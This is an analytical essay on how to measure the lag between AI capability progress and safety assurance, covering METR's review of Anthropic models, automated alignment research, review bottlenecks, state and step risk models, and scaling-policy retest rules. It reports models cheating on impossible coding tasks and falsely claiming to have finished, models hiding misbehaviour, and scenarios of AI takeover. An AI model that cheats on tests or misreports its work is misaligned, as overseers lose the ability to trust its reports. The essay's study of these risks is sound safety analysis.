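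The count of training runs is two because Model 3 and Model 4 finished after the cut-off. Model 2's run ended in July. Model 2 probably belongs with the assured models, since the risk report already disclosed it, but the count is three if the run ended after 15 July and the report's analysis did not cover the finished model. METR did consider the later models to some extent, since their scores are part of the AECI estimate. But its conclusions about October concern the pace of progress, its causes and the chance that it will speed up further, and its verdict of low risk applies to the models of 15 July. The count also does not measure how much stronger Model 4 is than Model 2.

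The estimate in effective compute requires the most guesswork. If Anthropic's effective compute grew 15-fold a year before October 2025, as in the earlier conversions, it would have grown 2.3-fold in 113 days. If progress since then has been 1.9 times as fast, and each AECI point corresponds to the same proportional increase in effective compute, the growth over 113 days is 4.9-fold. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speedup gives a range of about 3.5 to 10.

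We can check these assumptions against METR's other finding. Effective compute would be growing about 170-fold a year, so if training compute was still growing only fivefold, efficiency would have to improve about 34-fold a year instead of threefold. The compute needed for a given performance would then halve every 2.4 months, compared with every 7.6 months before. That rate of improvement is near the top of the range that researchers consider possible at the frontier. It could be real, since Anthropic is using AI to look for better methods. But AECI may also overstate the gain, or part of the gain may come from models that use more compute when they run.

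The threefold figure is also uncertain, because estimates of efficiency differ. If the earlier gain had been 30-fold a year, 113 days would come to a factor of 4.7 at the old pace and 19 at the new one.

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, 113 days of progress is equivalent to 215 days at that earlier pace, or about seven months. METR's interval gives a range of 5.6 to 10.4 months. The lowest estimate from its alternative analyses, 1.1, would reduce the figure to about four months, hardly more than the calendar delay. Seven months is the easiest of the four figures to explain to a non-specialist, and unlike the calendar delay, it shows that METR was reviewing models that were more than half a year behind by the earlier pace of progress. But it depends on the scale and the reference period, and 1.9 is an average over a year. The actual gain between July and November could have been larger or smaller,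 because Anthropic's progress comes in steps with each new model.

McCandlish wrote that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress, including where it stands against its safety policy. If that analysis gives dated AECI scores for Models 2, 3 and 4, outsiders can replace the yearly average with the actual gain over those 113 days.

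## What automation does to a constant lag

The 113-day delay at Anthropic was for one review. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, reviews that always take the same time will fall behind by more and more models.

### Five models in 22.5 months

Suppose a developer finishes five models, V, W, X, Y and Z, at months 0, 12, 18, 21 and 22.5. Each has 10 times the effective compute of the one before and doubles the pace of development, so the intervals between models are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. That is a steeper acceleration than METR measured at Anthropic, and it couldn't go on for long, because if the intervals kept halving, infinitely many models would appear before month 24.

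Assurance of each model starts on the day the developer finishes it and takes 6 months. The safety team can work on several models at once.

| Month | New model | Newest assured model | Lag in generations | Lag in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | W | V | 1 | 10 times |
| 18 | X | W | 1 | 10 times |
| 21 | Y | W | 2 | 100 times |
| 22.5 | Z | W | 3 | 1,000 times |

The team finishes every model on schedule, but W is still the newest assured model when Z appears. If the developer stopped at Z, the team would catch up at month 28.5.

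Suppose the lag stays at one generation, so the team finishes its work on each model by the time the next one appears. It has 12 months for V, 6 for W, 3 for X and 1.5 for Y.

A lag that is constant in generations can then sound like good news or like a very demanding target. When W appears, the newest assured model is 12 months old, and when Z appears, it is six weeks old. On a chart, that looks like safety work catching up. But the team now has an eighth of the time it had for V, and since it needed only 6 of those 12 months, it has to work four times as fast as it used to. A constant lag of one generation is reassuring as a record of the past, but forecasting that it will continue means assuming that assurance will speed up as fast as capability research.

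### The part that does not speed up

Whether assurance can keep up depends on how much of it AI can accelerate. Suppose that AI can speed up 4 of the 6 months by a factor s and cannot shorten the other 2. Assurance then takes

4/s + 2 months.

At s = 10 that is 2.4 months. The team finishes X before Y appears, but it finishes Y at month 23.4, almost a month after Z appears, so the lag rises to two generations. A larger s would not prevent this, because even if the first part took no time, the other 2 months would be longer than the 1.5 available.

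| Model | Time until the next model | Assurance at s = 10 | Assurance if s doubles with each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 12 months | 2.4 months | 6 months |
| W | 6 months | 2.4 months | 4 months |
| X | 3 months | 2.4 months | 3 months |
| Y | 1.5 months | 2.4 months | 2.5 months |

In the last column, AI speeds up the first part of assurance exactly as much as it speeds up development. The team still misses the deadline for Y because the fixed 2 months now take up four fifths of the assurance time, up from a third.

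The fixed share also matters at a more realistic pace. Suppose a developer releases a model every 6 months and takes 6 months to assure each one, 2 of which are fixed. If its progress speeds up 1.9 times, METR's estimate for Anthropic, a new model arrives every 3.2 months. To keep assurance one generation behind, the team must do the other 4 months of work about 3.5 times as fast. If 3 months were fixed, it would have to do the remaining 3 about 19 times as fast.

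A developer can start some of the fixed-time work early. If a month of it could run on a partly trained version of Y, the team would need 1.4 months after Y was finished and would meet the deadline. But the finished model may behave differently from the partly trained one, so the team might need to repeat some of that work. A single study can also use up the fixed time. The laboratory sessions in the biology trial took eight weeks.

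The split into 4 months and 2 months is invented. Nobody has published a breakdown of a real assurance process into work that AI shortens and work that it doesn't, but there is evidence about particular kinds of work.

### Known problems with a score attached

The best case for a large s comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents the job of training bad behaviour out of small language models. The paper covers ten known failures, including deception, giving way to jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, testing each method on one graphics chip for about half an hour and sharing the scores.

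The agents' best methods worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

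This doesn't directly give a value for s, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their advantage was luck. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

A second experiment was closer to real assurance. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model (158 on Epoch's index, against 156 for Sonnet 5). Training on this data raised the early version's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sixty hours is short even compared with the six weeks available for Y. However, the early version had already received some alignment-related training,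 and the audit covered only those ten failures.

The speed depended on having a quick test for each failure that used few resources. Some failures have no test, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may show up only when an agent works for days. With five agents, 150 half-hour training runs take about 15 hours. If each method needed a three-day trial, the same search would take 90 days. Running all 150 trials at once would take three days, but then the agents could not learn from each other's results. In a single test, cutting off the shared results reduced the gain from 23% to 17% of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues therefore think alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

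### People who have to read the results

If agents produce more evidence, someone has to check it. Software companies met this problem early, and He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured it at one company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged (code changes the company accepted) within a year. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

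Output per developer roughly doubled. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The company coped partly with more human review but mostly by moving review to AI tools. The share of changes that a person looked at fell from 89% to 68%, and the share a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Changes labelled as AI-written still took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to acceptance.

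Automation can lengthen the fixed part of assurance. Suppose one of the two fixed months consists of people reading results. If automation gives each reader twice as much to read and reading speed stays the same, the fixed part grows to 3 months. At s = 10 the total is then 3.4 months, and the team misses the deadline for X as well.

The company's solution of letting AI do more of the checking would bring the total down again. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the automated checks work. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure misses many defects, and a faulty feature on a customer-support platform is easier to reverse than a decision to release a dangerous model. In assurance, replacing human review with automated review may also mean changing the standard.

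AI review does not seem to have solved the problem of volume either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers at a large multinational company and found that those who had adopted AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up.

Developers' output rose about 12% when they started using AI and doubled only after about nine months, though part of that increase may reflect better models over the same period. If safety teams are similar, a team that first adopted these tools when X appeared would still be learning to use them when Z arrived 4.5 months later.

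### Evidence that is easy to produce and hard to judge

Reviewers who read every result could still misjudge some of them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., AISI, 2026) distinguishes crisp research tasks, such as writing code for an experiment, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. The worrying ones are those that people systematically misjudge.

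Deciding whether a model is safe involves at least two of these. Researchers can't release a powerful model to see whether it does something catastrophic, so they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and have to judge how informative these are. They also have to combine many results that may share a mistake. Suppose ten studies each have a one-in-ten chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If the errors all come from one shared assumption that has a one-in-ten chance of being false, the chance is one in ten. Studies by copies of the same model are especially likely to share mistakes.

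Bowkis and colleagues argue that automation makes such errors harder to find. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for, and reviewers may hurry when agents produce more work. The paper cites tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A false claim in a safety assessment might not be as easy to catch as these, because the test tasks were known to be impossible.

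The paper describes what could go wrong but does not measure how often it does. If its argument is right, a team could reach s = 10 in producing evidence without getting any faster at determining whether a model is safe. A developer that counted the evidence would then report a constant lag in generations while its safety assurance contained undetected errors.

Under the plan Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps researchers assess the next, in the hope that a small gap in capability keeps the job within the helper's ability. In the accelerating example, W is the strongest model the team has reason to trust when Z appears, and Z is three generations stronger. Sonnet 5 worked on a model only 2 points above it. A lag that grows in generations may therefore reduce s, because the team must either use weaker helpers or trust helpers it has not assured.

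### Why capability research may speed up more

Capability research also has parts that automation doesn't shorten, such as months-long training runs and human code review. The lag in generations grows only if automation speeds up assurance less than it speeds up development.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. This is a vertical gap, like the distance between required and attained safety on Barak's graph. Automation could narrow the gap because it frees researchers from routine coding and because agents leave detailed logs of their work. It could also widen the gap by producing more work to check, or by leaving researchers with too little hands-on experience to recognise errors. Safety may also be harder to accelerate than capability because it is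 harder to measure, especially if models hide misbehaviour.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements but do not try to measure the gap themselves. One proposal is to ask a company's safety and capability teams separately how much AI speeds them up. This would give a rough comparison of the two speedups, although METR's experience with Anthropic's staff polls suggests treating the answers with caution.

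*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forum post, offers a more detailed guess. Its author rated five areas of safety research and five of capability research on seven factors, such as how clear the feedback is and whether progress depends more on labour or compute. A higher total means AI is likely to speed up the area sooner. Capability areas averaged 6.45 and safety areas 5.21. The author spent about a week on the forecast, blended in ratings from three AI models and was quite uncertain about how to weight the factors.

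Clearer feedback gives capability research an advantage of about 1.2 points. Its greater dependence on compute reduces that advantage by about 1.1, since extra AI researchers help less when compute is the bottleneck. The other five factors add about 1.1 in its favour, which brings the overall difference to 1.24. Doubling the weight on compute would shrink that difference to about 0.14, so the forecast depends heavily on how far compute limits AI research. METR and Tadepalli disagree about how far it does so at Anthropic.

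The averages also hide large differences within safety research. Testing for dangerous capabilities scores 5.93 and alignment theory scores 4.04, compared with 5.37 for improvements to pretraining. An assurance standard that requires only capability tests might keep pace with new models even if one that depends on new theory does not.

A commenter on the post argued that long tasks would slow capability research more than safety research. To improve a model that can do a week's work, developers have to measure how well it does that work, which is slow. Much alignment research could still use tasks that take minutes or hours. Chen and colleagues expect the opposite for the hardest failures, which may appear only over days. Both could be right about different work. A jailbreak test takes minutes, but finding out whether a model stays honest through a week-long project takes at least a week.

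### Research that has to happen in order

Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, makes a more pessimistic argument in *A note about differential technological development*. Some research goes faster with more people, but some has to happen in sequence because each step depends on ideas from the one before. As an illustration, he imagines that aligning AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI roughly as capable as people in all areas) takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 form four 25-year projects, which can run side by side but won't finish sooner with more people.

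If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time for safety projects that need 25 years of sequential work. A research programme that completes all 900 years of divisible work but brings AGI two years closer would leave only 24 years for those projects. Soares concludes that researchers who justify capability work by the safety work it makes possible are often giving up the scarcer resource, calendar time. He thinks studying the behaviour of existing models is relatively easy to divide among researchers, but working out the right concepts for thinking about minds is not.

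One objection is that capability research may have sequential steps too, in which case work on its divisible parts would not bring AGI much closer. Soares's argument depends on safety research being more sequential than capability research. The history of machine learning partly supports this, since developers have made much of their progress by scaling up known methods, but it is hard to know in advance which problems will need a new idea.

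The limit may also move. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers and equipment or the technology for dividing their work and recombining it. Anthropic's teams of cooperating agents are an example of such technology. Better coordination could make some sequential research divisible, and *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* is a discussion thread, prompted by Soares's argument, seeking ways to do this. The same tools would help capability researchers.

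Trying many ideas at once can also help when a few are far better than the rest, because a larger sample is more likely to contain one of them. This is part of why 150 attempts beat the best human proposal in Chen and colleagues' experiment. But each attempt still takes just as long.

A sceptical reply to Soares questions which years matter. Its author thinks the important period runs from when people understand the basic shape of what will lead to AGI to when it becomes strongly superhuman, and guesses that each doubling of that period could be worth 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future. On this view, losing a year early on matters less than losing one near the end. Similarly, in the accelerating example, 6 months cover only half a generation just after V appears but at least two just after X, because Y and Z both arrive within that time.

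Sequential work, such as a chain of reasoning, goes faster with agents that think faster, but not with more agents. Neither shortens calendar-bound work, such as waiting for cells to divide. Suppose that of the 4 months of work that AI can speed up, 3 can be split freely among agents and 1 is sequential. A hundred agents working at human speed would cut the 3 months to about a day, but assurance would still take just over 3 months in total, slightly too long for X. If the agents also worked five times as fast, it would take 2.2 months. A developer that measures its speed-up by the number of agents it can run will overestimate s.

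Assurance work on a single model can probably be done mostly in parallel, since testers can run thousands of attacks at once. The sequential part is finding a flaw, fixing it and testing again. Soares's argument applies more strongly to the research needed to make a stricter standard possible. For example, adding testers won't shorten the lag if no one knows how to show that a model isn't scheming.

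### Fast releases and the gap in protection

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain why protection doesn't necessarily get worse when models arrive faster than people can respond to them. They compare the interval between important changes to a system with the time needed to assess a change and respond to it. When the interval is shorter, responses arrive late, but existing restrictions may already cover the change, or the developer may wait before putting it into use.

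Suppose Y and Z run under the restrictions the team tested for X, with no internet access and no ability to change the company's code. If those restrictions would hold against a model with 100 times the effective compute, the lag has grown to three generations without loss of protection. The size of each change also matters. GPT-5.4 scored barely higher than GPT-5.3 Codex, so a team that needed two months to respond to it would have been late but, judging by those scores, would have had little new to respond to.

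Waiting for assurance is harder when models build their own successors. In the example, development accelerates because the developer uses each model immediately. Suppose instead that it uses V from the start but each later model only after 6 months of assurance. When W appears at month 12, work on X continues at the old pace until month 18. X then arrives at month 21, Y at month 27 and Z at month 30. The lag when Z appears is two generations instead of three, but Z arrives 7.5 months later. A developer can keep unassured models out of use, but it loses much of the acceleration that made assurance fall behind.

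Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that protection can remain adequate for a while as the gap widens, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. Showing that protection is getting worse would require evidence that developers are putting significant changes into use before anyone can assess or contain them, which release dates alone don't provide. Protection can also fail for reasons unrelated to new models, as when Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons missed some traffic.

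## Which unit follows which risk

When a safety lag grows in one unit and shrinks in another, the unit to watch depends on the risk. Some risks grow the longer a model is in use, while others grow with how far its successor goes beyond anything people have studied.

### State and step risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in a dangerous situation, so it grows with the time spent there. A step risk comes from making a change and doesn't depend on how long the change takes. Stockpiles of nuclear weapons pose a state risk, because each year they exist brings another chance of war even if nobody invents anything new. The first test of a new weapon poses a step risk. Goff (2025) explains that this kind of risk disappears once the technology is established.

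Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turned the distinction into mathematics for technology as a whole. They study the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. If the danger per year at technology level A is δ(A), the total state risk is

∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The left side adds up the danger date by date, while the right side adds it up level by level, dividing each level's danger by the speed at which civilisation passes through it. Doubling the speed halves the total. Faster progress can therefore make the next few years more dangerous but the future as a whole safer. This holds only if technology eventually becomes very safe, because otherwise a catastrophe will happen at some point whatever the speed.

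Speed makes no difference to step risks, also called transition risks, as long as the danger of each experiment doesn't depend on how many others are running at the same time. Running an experiment earlier doesn't make it more or less dangerous.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that the result for state risk holds only if everything speeds up together. In one of their examples, technology raises the danger while safety measures multiply it by 1/(1 + t)² on a fixed schedule. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total danger is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A developer is in a similar position if its safety work takes a fixed number of months while its capability research accelerates.

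### Gan's model of an AI company

The economist Li Gan applied the same accounting to a single company. In Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the company divides its computing power among serving customers, improving its models and safety research. The chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet, is

λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the company's best model. The state hazard, h(F), is the danger per month of having a model of that capability in use. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger per unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by the speed of progress, dF/dt, gives a monthly rate. S is the company's stock of safety knowledge, which starts at zero. The factor e^(−S) halves each time S rises by 0.69.

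Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Without any safety knowledge, the total is

H = ∫ h(F) / (dF/dt) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

A slower company spends longer at each level and so accumulates more state hazard, but its step hazard stays the same.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability has to rise by 12 points, that each month adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard and that each point gained adds another 0.01. A company that takes 12 months accumulates 0.12 from each source, for a total of 0.24 and a 21% chance of catastrophe. If it takes 24 months, the state hazard, which builds up with time, doubles to 0.24, while the hazard from capability gains stays at 0.12. The total is then 0.36, so slowing down raises the chance of catastrophe to 30%.

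Safety research can reverse this. In Gan's scenario, a month of research at the company's usual effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard. At that rate, the 12-month and 24-month climbs are about equally dangerous, at 14% each. If safety research were twice as productive, the slower climb would be safer, at about 8% against 10% for the faster one. The case for going slower therefore depends on how much a month of safety research reduces later hazard, which Gan notes nobody has measured.

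### Three quarters of the danger in three months

The scenario starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, by which Gan means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Progress accelerates throughout, because compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research. The company covers the upper half of the capability range in about the last three months, and three quarters of the hazard falls in those months. A month at the final hazard rate would carry about a 70% chance of catastrophe.

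These numbers are all judgments or assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan set the productivity of safety research using the group's figure of a 40% chance of catastrophe under a regime of outside risk assessment. Gan also assumed that hazard is concentrated in the upper half of the range and that it splits evenly between state and step hazard at full speed. Even the duration is very uncertain, since the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for this stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

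Gan cites much lower estimates of the danger. The forecasting team Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the 75% is for an unregulated takeoff at full speed, whereas the 25% also covers futures where development is slower or governments regulate it well.

Whatever the right total is, the scenario shows that a constant lag in months can reveal little when progress accelerates. Gan's formulas for how capability and hazard rise at full speed can be used to calculate what a three-month lag covers at different dates.

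| Date | Capability gained in the previous three months | Share of total hazard in those months |
|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 4% of the range | 1% |
| Month 12 | 12% | 5% |
| Month 18 | 51% | 76% |

A safety team that stayed exactly three months behind would report the same lag throughout, even though it would miss almost none of the danger at month 3 and most of it at month 18.

### Months, capability or lead

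Misuse of a released AI model is mostly a state hazard. Criminals who use one to break into hospitals can do harm month after month, so the danger grows the longer the model is available without adequate safeguards. Gan's model is about loss of control, but its accounting can be extended to misuse. The relevant lag for misuse is the time since an AI model stronger than any assured one came into use. Loss of control is partly a state hazard too, since a misaligned AI model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer they use it.

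When a developer trains a successor that nobody has studied, its uncertainty about what the finished model will do depends on how far that model goes beyond the last one testers understood. This gap is the same whether training takes two months or six, so points on a capability index or doublings of effective compute measure the lag better than months do. Of the two, only effective compute gives the developer an estimate before the training run.

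The risk of losing a lead is different because it comes from waiting. A company that pauses until assurance catches up gives its rivals the length of the pause to overtake it. How much this matters depends on how long a rival needs to do so, which can differ from the number of months it trails by.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates these quantities for two countries. In the scenario, which draws partly on the AI Futures Project's judgments, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. The follower advances through its own research and by copying techniques that spread from the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. In Gan's calibration, copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. A follower with as much compute as the leader would rely less on copying and catch up in 4.4 months.

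Suppose both countries pause for 24 months. The capability gap stays the same, while the calendar lag, counted from the date when the leader was at the follower's present level, grows from 6 months to 30. But compute keeps growing in both countries, so a follower that secretly resumed work after the 24 months could catch up in 5.7 months, which halves the time the leader would have to respond. This danger should therefore be measured in months of catch-up time.

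### Two labs, each three months behind

In the next example, assurance trails capability by three months at two labs. The slower lab gains 1 point of capability a month and the faster lab gains 2. Progress is smooth, so the different ways of counting a calendar lag give the same result. Each point corresponds to about 1.2 times the effective compute, roughly as implied by Epoch's figures of 14 points and 15-fold compute growth a year. The hazards are the invented ones from before, 0.01 for each month and 0.01 for each point, without any safety knowledge.

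| | Slower lab | Faster lab |
|---|---|---|
| Lag in months | 3 | 3 |
| Lag in capability | 3 points | 6 points |
| Lag in effective compute | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| State hazard over the three months | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Step hazard over the three months | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Stop needed for assurance to catch up | 3 months | 3 months |

The lag in months correctly reflects the state hazard and how much of its lead each lab would give up by stopping, but it doesn't reflect the doubled step hazard. The lag in points does. The multiple of effective compute does so only after conversion into doublings, because the faster lab's multiple of 3 is less than twice the other lab's 1.7 but represents twice as many doublings.

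Even the match between months and state hazard depends on assuming that a month with a stronger model is no worse than a month with a weaker one. The faster lab's newest model is 6 points beyond anything assured, while the slower lab's is 3 points beyond. If the state hazard rises with capability, the faster lab is worse on both counts.

The comparison also depends on the period it covers. Over a full year, the faster lab gains 24 points and its total hazard is 0.36, against 0.24 for the slower lab. Over the same 12-point climb, the faster lab finishes in six months with a total hazard of 0.18. Comparing equal climbs makes sense if the danger ends at the top, as Gan's main scenario assumes, for example because an expert-level AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the lab would carry on to the next 12 points, the yearly comparison is fairer.

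Equal lags in months are even more misleading when we consider safety knowledge. If both labs gain safety knowledge at the same monthly rate, they have the same protection on any date, but the faster lab reaches any given level of capability with half as much protection as the slower lab had at that level.

### Three assumptions to doubt

Matching step hazard to capability assumes that a step is equally dangerous at any speed. According to a passage from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, so that doubling the rate more than doubles the monthly danger. Even then, stopping altogether would not minimise total risk, because existing technology poses some state risk. In a later abstract of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude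 that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high".

The slower lab becomes the safer one if the monthly step hazard grows with the square of speed, so that the faster lab's is four times the slower lab's. Over the 12-point climb, the faster lab then accumulates 0.24 of step hazard and 0.06 of state hazard, for a total of 0.30, compared with the slower lab's total of 0.24. Something like this is plausible because a lab in a hurry may start the next training run before anyone has understood the last one, and a flaw found in one model then comes too late to change the next. The effect would be hard to measure because no developer has trained the same sequence of models at two speeds.

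This assumption also affects what a pause achieves. Gan calculates that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research accomplished nothing, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the company later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. Stretching the takeoff to 30 months by giving capability research less compute would instead raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points if safety research accomplished nothing, because the company would spend longer at every level. But if speed itself makes steps more dangerous, the pause could add risk.

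Gan's main scenario makes a more doubtful assumption, that what the company learns from a weak model protects every later one equally well. Under this assumption, a 12-month pause at the start, with the freed compute going to safety research, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If half of the knowledge becomes useless during the takeoff, the same pause reduces it only to about 31%. The loss of readable chains of thought, which AISI has warned about, would make some safety knowledge useless in this way.

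If safety knowledge wears out as capability grows, judging how much of the safety evidence still applies requires knowing how far capability has advanced since it was gathered, as well as its age in months. Suppose a company has 1.5 units of safety knowledge, enough to cut the hazard to 22% of its unprotected level. If half of any knowledge is lost over the full capability range, the company has 1.06 units left after crossing half the range, and the hazard rises to 35% of its unprotected level. At full speed, crossing half the range takes about 15 months at the beginning of the takeoff and three months at the end.

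Waiting can also make safety research more productive, since researchers then have stronger models to study and to help with the work. Gan tested a version in which the productivity of safety research triples over the takeoff while half of the knowledge wears out. The best time to begin the pause moved from the start to about month 9, and the remaining risk fell from 30% to 27%. When no knowledge wore out, the start was still the best time.

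Finally, Gan multiplies both hazards by the same protection factor, but real safety work often reduces one hazard more than the other. Output filters and account bans make a released model harder to misuse, but they do little about a model that behaves deceptively during training. Methods for detecting deception in a half-trained model may do little against a criminal with a jailbreak. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which applies the same model to competing labs, keeps the single factor.

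Separating the factors would change which work is worth doing. Over the 12-point climb, halving only the state hazard cuts the slower lab's total by a quarter, from 0.24 to 0.18, and the faster lab's by a sixth, from 0.18 to 0.15. Halving only the step hazard also cuts the slower lab's total by a quarter, but it cuts the faster lab's by a third. Work that makes training safer therefore becomes relatively more valuable as development speeds up. A lab that recorded one safety lag for both kinds of protection could appear to be keeping up because its filters were current, even if its methods for studying new models were several steps behind.

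### Safety requirements that rise and fall

The reasoning so far assumes that each unit of capability, or each month at a given level, carries a fixed danger. In Gan's scenario, the danger per unit of capability instead rises steadily along the full-speed path, to nine times its starting value. The scenario covers capability only up to expert-level AI.

One can describe the requirement as a safety tax, the investment in safety that developers must make, beyond their spending on capability, to be safe enough. This tax is arguably low for the first human-level systems, highest for mildly to moderately superhuman ones, and lower again for very strong ones.

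The risk would start low because a system about as capable as a person has few ways of causing an existential catastrophe. Such a system would struggle to build a power base, and it would need vast computing resources to secretly become a rival AI developer. It could try to steer its own company from within, but staff who know of the danger would be watching for that.

It would fall later because safety methods would mature. The first ways of building a powerful mind may need constant supervision, but further research could find designs whose thinking is safe by construction. Moderately superhuman systems may also have worked out much of the theory by the time strongly superhuman ones arrive.

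The middle is worst partly because automation is likely to be uneven there. AI may do some kinds of research at superhuman speed while others still depend on people. Capability research seems more likely than safety research to speed up first, though the reverse is possible in principle. Capability research has clearer measures of success, and deciding which directions are safe may take a kind of philosophical judgment that AI systems acquire late.

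One reason to doubt the decline is that training gives the weakest feedback on questions without clear right answers, so a system could be superhuman at science and still make disastrous mistakes about what people would want on reflection. A new way of building AI could also make the accumulated safety methods obsolete. The decline also depends on work that people and AI systems do beforehand, and a developer that rushed through the intermediate stage without studying its models might never find the more efficient methods.

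Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* finds a similar rise and fall in risk for society as a whole. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, the curve comes from policy, because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. A fall for that reason would depend on wealth and political choices, so even a perfect scale of AI capability could not be used to locate the peak.

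If the requirement does peak, the same lag can mean that a new model gets too little safety effort or more than enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the share of effort that must go to safety rises steadily from 5% at 100 points to 40% at 130, then falls steadily to 10% at 160. A developer's most capable assured model is always 10 points behind its newest, and each new model gets the share of safety effort that was enough for that assured model. When the newest model is at 130, the assured one is at 120 and needed about 28%, so the new model has a serious shortfall of about 12 percentage points. When the newest model is at 150, the assured one is at 140 and needed 30%, but the new model needs only 20%, so the developer is already doing more than enough, although nobody has yet shown it.

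Months, generations and effective compute all measure the distance between the same two models, so changing units doesn't help. A developer that crosses the peak of risk quickly spends less time with its most dangerous models in use, but also has less time to learn how to make them safe.

A lag that followed risk would have to weight every month and every point by the danger at that level. In Gan's notation, that means knowing h and k, and any calculated figure includes their uncertainty. In the scenario, the last three months of the takeoff carry a 65% chance of catastrophe if none has happened before. If the hazard keeps the same shape but the total risk is 25%, the chance for those three months is about 20%. With a total risk of 5%, the low end of the researchers' medians, it is about 4%.

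## The units that policies, pacing proposals and laws use

Nobody can yet weight each month and each point of capability by its danger, so rules for AI developers use simpler units. Rules about when to retest limit how out of date the safety evidence can become. If a developer must retest every six months, its evidence can be up to six months old, and if it must retest whenever effective compute quadruples, its newest model can have up to four times the effective compute of the last one it tested.

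### When companies test again

Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It required the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and at least every three months. The three-month limit covered improvements that use little compute, such as better tools or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

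The tests also had to show that a model with six times the effective compute of the one tested would still be below the danger level, so that the result would remain valid until the next test, due at four times.

Anthropic loosened this system in October 2024. It extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushing the tests, but kept the fourfold trigger. Anthropic (2026) explains in its policy changelog that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and that the extra days had let its staff get better performance out of the model. It also admitted that in one area its staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, because they had no method for confidently predicting how a larger model would behave.

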